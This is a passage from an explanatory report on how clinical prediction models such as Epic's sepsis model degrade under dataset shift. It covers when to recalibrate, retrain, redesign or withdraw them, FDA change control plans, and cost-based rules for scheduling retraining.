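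In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version of Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts system near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score in the relevant period, the AUROC was 0.86. When they tested whether each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one to spare their staff. Doing so lowered the AUROC to 0.53, since an early false alert could hide a later correct one.

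By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model for live predictions, according to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Ageing a copy of the model

Outside researchers can't freely retrain Epic's model or run it on old records, so journalists at the health news site STAT and researchers at MIT built imitations. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues used records of about 50,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. They trained models on patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict sepsis six hours ahead, then tested them on later years without retraining. They used one set of features similar to Epic's, with diagnoses, laboratory results and medications, and another similar to that of a Dascena product, which uses age and six vital signs. The table gives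 AUROCs for logistic regression and for a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements hour by hour.

| Features and model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic-like, network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic-like without diagnosis codes, network | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic-like, regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
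| Epic-like without diagnosis codes, regression | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Vital signs, network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Vital signs, regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The network with Epic-like features did barely better than guessing. The hospital had switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015, and a model trained only on the old codes could not use the new ones. Without the features that relied on codes, the network's score fell by 0.045 instead of 0.204. Yang and colleagues conclude that the switch was a major cause of the decline in the Epic-like models, but this is true only of the network. The regression's score fell by 0.08 with or without the codes.

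Something else must have changed, possibly the label. Sepsis-3 dates a suspected infection partly by when doctors take samples. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples in a patient's first ten hours, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 hours after admission to 12. Screening samples for MRSA, a resistant bacterium, fell by 86%. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect changes in testing rather than in how patients' illness looked.

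Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't show that Epic's own model decayed in this way. The imitations lack some of the original's features, and a hospital might have retrained the model in the meantime. Fernández-Narro and colleagues found their break around the coding change in the same database, so the two results are not independent. But Finlayson and colleagues describe a similar case from elsewhere, in which a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital changed its data management software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently. The developers solved the problem by changing how they prepared the inputs.

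*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives a similar example in numbers of patients, which are easier to picture than a fall in AUROC. It applies a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 to 100 intensive care patients from 2017–2019, 11 of whom have sepsis. The model misses one more of the 11 and gives false alarms for seven more of the other 89 than it would if it performed as well as in the earlier period.

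### Four systems that nobody changed

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) avoids the doubts about imitations by studying live systems. It followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. All four had passed a validation test, and nobody changed their parameters, features or alert thresholds during the study. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, which is almost the same job as that of the risk score in this report's imagined hospital. System B predicts sepsis, System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

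Besides the AUROC, Kopanitsa measured calibration with a line fitted to the log odds,

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b log [q / (1 − q)],

where q is the predicted risk and p the observed frequency. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so that the differences between patients' real risks are smaller than the model suggests.

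| System | AUROC at validation | First 6 months | Later | Slope at validation | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If the intercept and the slope of 0.71 come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 70% now corresponds to an actual risk of 56%, and a predicted risk of 5% to an actual risk of 8%. Some researchers instead estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, in which case a negative value means that predictions are too high on average. The paper doesn't specify the method, and the two interpretations require different corrections.

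Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. Systems A and B support this, since their calibration slopes clearly fell in the first six months while their AUROCs hardly moved. But System D's AUROC had fallen by 0.03 after six months and by 0.07 at the end, the largest fall of the four, while its slope changed the least. A hospital would have needed to track both measures to detect all four declines.

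The study then compared the monthly slopes with possible warning signs. For each sign, it reports how many standard deviations the slope changes when the sign rises by one standard deviation.

| Warning sign | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which features are available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
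| Change in how common the outcome is | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing and late inputs tracked the decline much better than demographics did. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. A hospital can count missing inputs at each prediction, whereas the outcomes for System C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

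The finding is useful, but it shows only associations, and two quantities that both drift over two years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Demographics seem to have changed little at this organisation, so the study doesn't show how much a demographic change would matter somewhere that gained a new district or a children's ward. Kopanitsa reports that the operational signs changed before or alongside performance, but doesn't give a typical warning time or a false alarm rate, both of which a team would need to set an alert.

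Part of the decline may have another explanation. If doctors acted on high scores and kept some of those patients out of intensive care, the labels would make System A look overconfident even if it had not become outdated. The slopes fell most in Systems A and B, which used an escalation list and live alerts to prompt staff to act. Kopanitsa mentions this feedback but did not model it. Other researchers can't easily check this explanation because the paper does not name the four systems and access to the data is restricted.

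### Models that held up

Some models have lasted much better. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals, then tested all six on patients from later years up to 2021, including the pandemic. No model's AUROC differed significantly between years. At the specialised heart and diabetes hospital, the sepsis model's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 in 2021, and the model produced no surge of alerts.

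The community hospital's sepsis model was less steady than its AUROC suggests.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |

Alerts became 45% more common, although sepsis did not. Even if the model had caught every case, the share of alerts that were correct would have fallen from 14% in 2018 to 10% in 2021. The rise in alerts began before COVID-19, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link it to the growing number of observations in patients' records each year. They conclude that the models lost no clinical utility, because an analysis weighing correct alerts against false ones at different risk thresholds found no significant differences between years. This does not show that there were no differences.

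The conditions were also easier than in live use. The researchers ran the models on stored records, so no doctor acted on the scores, and they judged each prediction at the end of the patient's stay, when the record was fullest. They may have improved the models themselves by removing features that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, the kind of feature that weakened Epic's first model.

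Other results also show that decline is not inevitable. Dutta and colleagues saw no week-to-week drift in the second Epic model, though they followed it for less than six months. The network that used only vital signs lost just 0.016 in the Boston data over about nine years. These results do not establish that models last longer when they rely on vital signs rather than hospital records, because the regression with the same vital signs lost 0.047, and the German models held their AUROCs with laboratory results, medications and clinical notes among their features.

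### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is an example from outside hospitals of a model whose setting changed, and its developers revised it several times. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate from web searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness, before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its official reports. The developers had chosen search terms whose popularity matched past flu seasons. The model missed the start of the H1N1 pandemic in spring 2009, and they revised it later that year.

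Its estimates then became too high instead of too low. Finlayson and colleagues, citing "The Parable of Google Flu" (Lazer and colleagues, 2014), describe a model that steadily worsened until it markedly overestimated flu. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's own search engine were a likelier cause than alarm in the news. For example, the engine had begun to suggest related searches, which could increase flu searches even if people were no more ill. Because illness (y) leads to searches (x), this is a change in P(x|y) in the 2012 vocabulary, and Google had probably caused it.

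Google revised the model again in 2013, and in 2014 it added the CDC's own data. It stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 and offered the search data to public health researchers so they could build their own models. Google described the decision as a handover and did not cite the errors as a reason. The CDC published its figures with a delay of only a week or two, so the labels needed to correct the overestimates were available throughout the period when the service was wrong.

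## When is an update enough, and when is redesign needed?

Google revised its flu model three times before it stopped publishing estimates. Any team that finds a harmful shift faces a similar choice between correcting the model, rebuilding it and switching it off. The table lists the main responses, ordered by how far back in development each one goes.

| Response | Shift it answers | What it assumes |
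|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Recording faults | The cases and their risks have not changed |
| Adjust for new class proportions | Prior probability shift | P(x given y) is the same |
| Recalibrate | Any shift that makes risks too high, too low or too extreme | The model still ranks cases well |
| Reweight old cases and refit | Covariate shift | P(y given x) is the same, and the old data include every kind of new case |
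| Retrain on new labels | Concept shift, or several changes at once | Recent labels are plentiful and mean what they used to |
| Change the features or the data collection | A missing variable, or a group absent from the old data | The new data exist at the moment of prediction |
| Redefine the label or the intended use | A change in what the label records or in the decision the score serves | People can agree on what the score is for |
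| Withdraw the system | Any harmful shift | Staff do better without the model |

Redesign begins at the step after retraining, with changes to the features and the data collection. A team doesn't have to follow the steps in order, since a hospital can pause a dangerous model at once and then spend months working out how to fix it. The first step on the list may be enough. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, note that a team can sometimes restore a model just by correcting errors that a new data standard introduced.

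### Adjusting for new class proportions

Suppose a team trained a classifier on equal numbers of positives and negatives. It flags 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, so it used to flag half of all cases. Now it flags 26%. If each class still looks the same and π is the new share of positives, then

0.26 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π),

which gives π = 0.16/0.8, or 20%. The team has estimated the new class proportions without a single new label.

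The scores also need correcting. *Shift Happens* gives the standard rule, which multiplies each class's old probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a case with a score of 0.6:

- positive: 0.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24
- negative: 0.4 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64
- corrected score: 0.24/(0.24 + 0.64) = 0.27

A case with an old score of 0.8 is now equally likely to be positive or negative. In the hospital's epidemic, the share of patients with a fast heart rate rose from 20% to 24.4%. The same two steps recover the new share of intensive care patients (20%) and the correct risks (49% and 11%).

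The precision of the estimate depends on how well the classifier separates positives from negatives. With 1,000 new cases, the standard error of the 20% estimate is about 1.7 percentage points. For a weak classifier that flags 60% of positives and 50% of negatives, it would be about 16 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

The correction can also do harm if the shift is of another kind. In training, 90% of flagged cases and 10% of the others were positive. If those risks still hold, as they might under covariate shift, the new share of positives is 31% instead of 20%, and the score of 0.6 needs no correction. If the classifier flagged only 5% of a large batch, the formula would give a negative share of positives, which is a sign that the cases within at least one class have changed.

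Sometimes a team knows the new class proportions but not what kind of shift occurred. *Shift Happens* gives the example of a model that distinguishes subtypes of a disease and is then used in another country. That country may have records of how common each subtype is but none of the measurements the model uses, so retraining is impossible. The team can still adjust the predictions until their average matches the known proportions. If those proportions are exact, the right form of adjustment is guaranteed to reduce the average loss, whatever the type of shift.

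The right form of correction depends on the loss function. After the new treatment halved everyone's risk, the hospital's model predicted intensive care for 10% of patients on average, when the true share was 5%. Subtracting 5 percentage points from every prediction is guaranteed to improve the Brier score. But it turns the model's predictions of 30% and 5% into 25% and 0%, so doctors would see a risk of zero for four patients in five. Multiplying every patient's odds by 0.44 also brings the average down to 5%, but gives predictions of 16% and 2.3%, close to the true risks of 15% and 2.5%.

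### Recalibration

Multiplying the odds by a constant is the simplest form of recalibration. It adds the same amount to every patient's log odds, which changes only the intercept of the calibration line. A fuller version also estimates the slope, but the team needs to match individual predictions with outcomes to do this. It can correct predictions that have become too extreme, as they did in the intensive care model that Kopanitsa followed, where the slope fell to 0.71.

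Recalibration can't improve how a model ranks patients, because it raises or lowers scores without changing their order. The AUROC of Kopanitsa's model fell from 0.82 to 0.78, and it would still be 0.78 after recalibration. Recalibration also can't separate two groups of patients who have the same score but different risks.

A gap between predictions and outcomes doesn't always need correcting. Davis and colleagues followed LACE+, a model that Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses to compare its rate of unplanned returns with the rate expected for its patients. The ratio of observed to expected returns was stable for two and a half years and then may have started to fall. If the reason was better care, recalibrating the model would push the ratio back to 1 and hide the improvement. But if doctors used the same scores to decide on treatment, the scores would be too high and need correcting.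 Davis and colleagues therefore recommend maintaining benchmarking models centrally, at the largest relevant scale, and models for individual decisions more locally.

### Refitting and retraining

Reweighting the old cases helps some models and harms others. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict whether people smoke, using 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 others whose ages could differ. Giving more weight to participants of the ages common in the test group reduced the harm that the age difference did to a simple linear model. It made a more flexible model worse, as expected if only the linear model was misspecified. The researchers also tried removing the effect of age from every feature, a common way to deal with a nuisance variable, but this made predictions worse in every configuration.

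Retraining on new labels can adapt a model to concept shift because it doesn't require P(y|x) to stay the same. But the team may have few new labels. A hospital that sees 20 patients a day, or about 600 a month, might have only about 60 intensive care cases among them, and a model with 50 features fitted to one month's records would mostly reproduce chance patterns. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on recent cases discards what the existing model has learned, can overfit and may be no more accurate than recalibration.

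### Choosing the smallest adequate update

Clinical researchers have developed tests for choosing between these updates. One that Davis and colleagues cite is the closed testing procedure of Vergouwe and colleagues (2017), designed for logistic regression. It uses new patients with known outcomes to compare a full revision, which re-estimates every coefficient, with simpler options:

1. Compare the revision with the original model. If the revision isn't significantly better, keep the original.
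2. Otherwise, compare it with a model that has only a new intercept. If the revision isn't significantly better, use the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with a model that has a new intercept and slope. If the revision isn't significantly better, use that model, and if it is, use the revision.

The procedure selects the smallest update that can't be distinguished from a full revision using the available data, which reduces the risk of overfitting at small hospitals. However, its choice depends on the number of patients as well as the model. The procedure may keep a bad model when there are too few patients to show that another is better, and it may select an unnecessary update when there are many. With a new intercept, the hospital's scores were within 1 percentage point of the true risks after the new treatment, but with about 25,000 patients the procedure would usually reject this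 update as inadequate.

Davis and colleagues likewise criticize such methods in general for testing statistical rather than clinical significance, and for not checking whether the chosen update makes the model good enough to use. They suggest, among other improvements, giving more weight to accuracy near the risk levels at which doctors change their decisions. They don't say what a hospital should do if no update is good enough. A sensible rule is to set a minimum standard before any testing, use the smallest update that meets it, and redesign or withdraw the model if none does.

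### Where updates stop working

A model that misses the standard after every update may need different features. Suppose the hospital starts giving most patients a drug that slows the heart, and a fast heart rate becomes equally common among those who will need intensive care and those who won't. The best possible model based on heart rate now gives everyone a risk of 10%, however many new labels it learns from. The hospital needs another measurement, such as the breathing rate. A typical sign is that a model retrained on plenty of recent data still falls short and adding more doesn't help. But the outcome may have become harder to predict from any measurement, so the team should try the new one on a sample of patients before it rebuilds the system.

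The new feature must also be available when the model makes its prediction. Poddar, Marwaha and colleagues (2024), in *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, describe a model that predicts whether a patient with chronic inflammation of the colon will need surgery within six months. The model uses the patient's medications, but prescriptions that a doctor changed during the visit did not reach the hospital's data warehouse in time. The team solved the problem by asking clinicians to enter these changes on a form.

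A change in the label is harder to notice, because retraining can appear to work. Suppose the hospital opens an intermediate care unit, which takes 60 of every 100 patients who would have gone to intensive care. A model retrained to predict "intensive care within 48 hours" will learn the new pattern, and its calibration and AUROC may be excellent. But it will count the 60 as patients who stayed well, and doctors will lose the warnings they need. If the team redefines the label as needing either unit, the old records are still correct, since all such patients used to go to intensive care. The original model may then need no change. In this case redesign is less work than retraining, though people have to agree on the new definition.

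If the developers have no data on cases like the new ones, they have to collect some. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure model trained only on men. Reweighting can't help because there are no women's records to weight, and more records of men won't help either. Until the developers collect records of women, the hospital has no good reason to trust the model's scores for women. Collecting enough cases can take a long time. If a new children's ward admits four children a day and 10% of them need intensive care, the hospital will wait about 250 days for its first 100 intensive care cases.

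Finally, the decision the model served may change while the data stay the same. Poddar and colleagues advise teams to state before deployment which decision a model will affect, who will see its output and when, what they can do in response, and for which patients. Their colon model helps gastroenterologists decide whether to recommend a consultation with a surgeon. If the hospital wanted to use it to book operating theatres for the following month, even an accurate probability of surgery within six months would be the wrong quantity.

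Davis and colleagues followed Vanderbilt's model of suicide risk from December 2019 to January 2022. In a typical month of the first year, the model flagged 19 patients for every one who had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within 30 days. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136, because the hospital had started to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original kind of patient it was 22, so the model had hardly deteriorated where it was first used. If suicidal behaviour is rarer in the broader group, more of the flagged patients will be false alarms even if the model ranks them just as well, and retraining can't make the outcome more common. The hospital has to decide whether screening 136 people to find one is worthwhile. Davis and colleagues think it may be, but recommend looking more closely at particular clinics and groups.

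Tests on a model's inputs and errors aren't designed to detect a change in its purpose, so the team needs a written record of that purpose. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) recommends an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. Safety engineers write them for systems such as aircraft controls. If the hospital had one for its risk score, anyone proposing a new use could see which parts of the argument no longer applied.

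### Does frequent retraining make redesign unnecessary?

A team could reasonably retrain every week without diagnosing the shift. Retraining doesn't require anyone to know what changed, and it can adapt the model to a gradual shift that no single alarm would detect. If the model has hundreds of features, retraining can often make it rely on others when one becomes less useful, so developers would rarely have to add new ones. For a spam filter whose users report unwanted messages within hours, frequent retraining may be enough for years.

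But retraining doesn't change the label, which cases are available, or what the model is for. After the intermediate care unit opened, weekly retraining would only fit the model to the wrong target sooner. Retraining also could not add records of women to a study that recruited only men, or determine whom Vanderbilt should screen.

Retraining can also undo a model's benefit if doctors' responses to its warnings have changed the labels in the new training data. Davis and colleagues call this "updating away useful signals" and say that researchers still need methods that avoid it. A team that retrains more often may lose the benefit sooner.

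Frequent retraining can also hide a slow decline. Suppose a team accepts each new version if its AUROC is no more than 0.02 below the previous version's. A model that loses 0.01 a month will pass every check and be 0.12 worse after a year. Comparing each version with a fixed minimum would reveal the decline, and the team would have to ask why newer data no longer helped. Frequent retraining therefore makes redesign necessary less often, but redesign is still needed at times, mainly when the problem lies in the features.

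### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model requires neither a diagnosis of the problem nor new data, so it can come first, as it did when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. It may also be the only response available. Davis and colleagues point out that a hospital that buys a model may not be licensed to recalibrate or retrain it, and may not know how the developer trained it. Some developers release regular updates, but a hospital whose patients change between updates can only wait for the next one, put up with the errors or switch the model off.

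After a shift, a model should be compared with care without it, rather than with its own past performance. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, alerts led to treatment that prevented 20 cases of illness. If a shift halved the number of patients the model caught in time, the alerts would still prevent 10 cases. Switching the model off would be a mistake unless false alerts did more harm than the alerts prevented, for instance by taking nurses away from other patients.

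A hospital can also withdraw a model for some patients only, such as the children in its new ward. Davis and colleagues say guidance is still needed on what to do when a model gets worse for one group but stays accurate for the rest. They add that clinicians may notice a model is failing before monitoring detects it, and may find that a model is no longer useful even though its accuracy hasn't changed. Going back to an earlier version is a milder option, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. If the patients have changed, the earlier version will probably be out of date too.

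### Which updates American regulators approve in advance

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States generally need a new review by the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the planned changes without another submission.

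The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission and includes a flowchart and example scenarios.

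The guidance replaced an earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024), which has the same three parts. The hypothetical examples in the earlier version show which changes a plan could cover and which it could not.

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing too much sensitivity | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
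| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Using new smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or offering a version to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancers | Faster detection, with accuracy above a set level | Using data from patients outside the intended population |

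Most of the changes in the last column are redesigns that involve a new prediction target, a new kind of input, a new user or a new population. The version for patients, for example, would change only the decision, since the software would analyse the same lesions but advise people with no medical training.

Whether the FDA requires a new submission depends on whether the company specified the change and its test in advance and whether the device keeps its intended use, rather than simply on whether the change is an update or a redesign. The 2024 text allows a plan to include limited new inputs, such as the patient's age, even though adding a feature is a redesign. The ventilator company only wants to retrain its model, but it needs a new submission because it can't use the reference standard, the source of the correct answers, that it named in its plan. The FDA also says that most changes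 to a device's indications, the conditions and patients it is meant for, would be hard to assess before they happen.

A plan is therefore most useful for shifts that a company can foresee, such as a new model of scanner or a growing supply of data about a small group. The 2024 text recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific changes, so it is poorly suited to responding to a pandemic. Companies may propose automatic updates, preferably within stated limits, and should explain how they will notice worse performance in a subgroup and whether they have a plan to return to an earlier version. These are recommendations, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally.

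The law also limits how far a series of small changes to one device can move the standard for others. Companies bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. Under the U.S. Code, the comparison must use the existing device as it was before any changes made under its plan. According to the 2024 guidance, the changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

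Some of the rules are unfinished. The FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once on the market. Other countries may also adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). An international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how they could do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

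## When is retraining worth its cost?

A company with permission to update its model still has to decide when an update is worth making. Retraining takes computing power and engineers' time, and every new model may bring new errors. Waiting does no harm if the alarm was false, but after a real shift the bad predictions continue. The team seldom knows whether the shift is real, so the decision depends on the probability p that it is, and on how much would be lost by retraining needlessly or by waiting after a real shift.

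### Two thresholds for one decision

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) recommends retraining when p > C/B, where C is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed and B is the loss from keeping the old model after a real shift. Katz's *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) gives the condition p > C/(C + W), where W is the extra loss from waiting when the model is out of date.

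Both formulas come from the same four outcomes. Let R be what the team pays if it retrains after a real shift.

| | No real shift | Real shift |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | C | R |
| Wait | 0 | B |

Retraining has an expected cost of (1 − p)C + pR, and waiting has an expected cost of pB. Retraining is therefore cheaper when

p > C / (C + B − R).

If a retrain costs the same whether or not the shift is real, R equals C and the threshold is C/B. If the team counts the cost only when the retrain was unnecessary, R is zero and the threshold is C/(C + B), which has the form C/(C + W).

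In one of Katz's examples, a retrain costs about $1,000 and an outdated model loses $500 a day.

| Days the old model would stay in use | Loss from waiting | C/B | C/(C + W), with W equal to that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | $2,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | $5,000 | 20% | 17% |
| 30 | $15,000 | 7% | 6% |

The formulas are most likely to lead to different decisions when the costs of waiting and retraining are close. Suppose the old model would stay in use for four days and p is 40%, so waiting costs $800 on average. If the team counts the $1,000 cost of every retrain, it should wait. If it counts that cost only when a retrain is unnecessary, the average is $600 and it should retrain.

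Computing and wages cost the same in both cases, so C/B is the safer formula for most teams. C/(C + W) gives the same answer if W is the net loss from waiting, B − C. Katz defines W as an excess loss, so the formulas give different answers only when a team enters the full loss as both B and W.

Retraining may also fix only part of the problem. If the new model removes three-quarters of the $2,000 loss, R is $1,500 and the threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

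The probability p that a harmful shift has occurred depends on how common such shifts are, so it differs from the significance level of a test. Suppose harmful shifts occur in one month in 10, and a monitor detects 80% of them but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other months. Then 8% of all months have a true alarm and 4.5% have a false one, so p after an alarm is 64%. If harmful shifts occur in only one month in 50, p after an alarm is about 25%. With a threshold of 50%, the team should retrain in the first case and wait in the second. Katz suggests assuming a higher chance of a shift around product launches, price changes and new policies.

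### A series of decisions

A team that waits today can decide again tomorrow with more evidence, and each retrain affects how much the next one is worth. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore look for the series of decisions that minimises

α × (number of retrains) + the sum of the error rates in each period,

where α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a hospital scores 600 patients a month, an error costs $100 and a retrain costs $6,000, then α is 6,000/60,000, or 0.1.

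Suppose also that one month of newer data changes the error rate by at most L = 0.5 percentage points. Retraining after *a* months and then using the new model for *b* months can save at most *a* × *b* × L. If the hospital retrains every four months, each retrain saves at most 4 × 4 × 0.005 = 0.08, which is less than its cost of 0.1. Retraining every five months could be worthwhile, since the limit is then 0.125. Regol and colleagues prove a looser bound that also covers uneven schedules. The best plan for T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrains, which is seven a year in this example.

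The paper's own method forecasts how well future models will perform and accounts for uncertainty in those forecasts. On six of seven datasets, it had the lowest combined cost of the methods tested. On electricity prices, a schedule chosen with perfect foresight included no retraining when the cost of retraining was high and an average of 5.6 retrains when it was low. ADWIN, a detector with an adaptive window, triggered about one retrain in each case because its trigger does not depend on cost.

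### Schedules and alarms

Many teams skip these calculations and retrain on a schedule. One engineer in the interview study *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained a model daily so that performance would never suffer for more than a day.

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by alarms in 3,933 simulated runs. One policy retrained at fixed intervals, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third when the drift detector ADWIN signalled a change. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream, and each new model went into service after a delay of 3 to 2,050 cases. The data were artificial streams of 10,000 cases, network traffic with intrusions, and loan records.

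In half of the comparisons, the model also updated slightly after every labelled case. The choice of retraining policy then hardly mattered, because the small updates had already adapted the model to the drift by the time a policy triggered a full retrain. In 54 paired comparisons, no difference met the study's standard for practical importance, and never retraining did about as well as any other policy.

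Without those updates, the policies differed widely. The table gives average accuracy after the drift on the artificial streams.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly won under abrupt and gradual drift. It trailed the error threshold by 4 points under recurring drift, in which the relation between features and label switched back and forth every 1,000 cases, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.14). On the loan records, the schedule led under all three kinds of drift.

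The alarms did worse mainly because they triggered retrains at the wrong time. When the delay was short, the error-threshold policy retrained an average of 11.7 times before an abrupt drift and never after it. A longer delay raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, because the policy couldn't start a new retrain while one was in progress and so still had some left when the drift came. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30% of its allowed retrains.

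Delay can also disrupt a retraining schedule. When a retrain was due every 500 cases and the delay was 520 cases, the system skipped every other retrain and completed only about 10 of the 20 budgeted.

The design put alarm-based retraining at a disadvantage. Dasari set the error threshold at 27%, while the normal error rate was about 24%. The policy averaged errors over 200 cases, and chance alone moves that average by about 3 percentage points, so frequent false alarms were inevitable. On the artificial streams, the drift always came at the halfway point, when a schedule still had about half its retrains left. Retrains were also limited in number but carried no penalty within that limit, so a policy gained nothing by leaving some unused.

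Alarms did better in Katz's simulation, where each retrain added to the total cost. A second copy of the model learned from each new batch, and the system retrained when the gap between that copy and the deployed model grew unusually large for the deployed model's age. This rule beat a tuned schedule in all 72 settings with a shift, and its total cost was about two-thirds of the schedule's on average. When there was no shift, the rule retrained 1.4 times on average, while the schedule retrained 47 times. The rule's advantage over a cumulative-sum test averaged only about 2.5%. The simulation used a simple model that allowed exact probability updates, which are seldom possible with larger models.

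*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) also reports good results with alarms. Across 400 experiments, retraining after an alarm was only slightly less accurate than constant retraining and needed far fewer new models. This is compatible with Dasari's result, because constant retraining had no limit on the number of retrains. Alarms can reduce that number, but when it is fixed in advance, a schedule may time the retrains better.

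Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, let software learn from experience when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The model's F1 score was 0.21, compared with 0.17 under a schedule that updated it about six times as often. But a model that predicted a delay for every flight would have scored about 0.30, so the result is weak evidence about when to update a useful model.

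Retraining can often be much less frequent than daily. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that accuracy stayed stable when models that each covered many products were retrained less often, and that moving from continuous to monthly retraining cut computing costs by about 75%. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that less frequent retraining also kept forecasts consistent from one update to the next.

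### A shift that did not call for retraining

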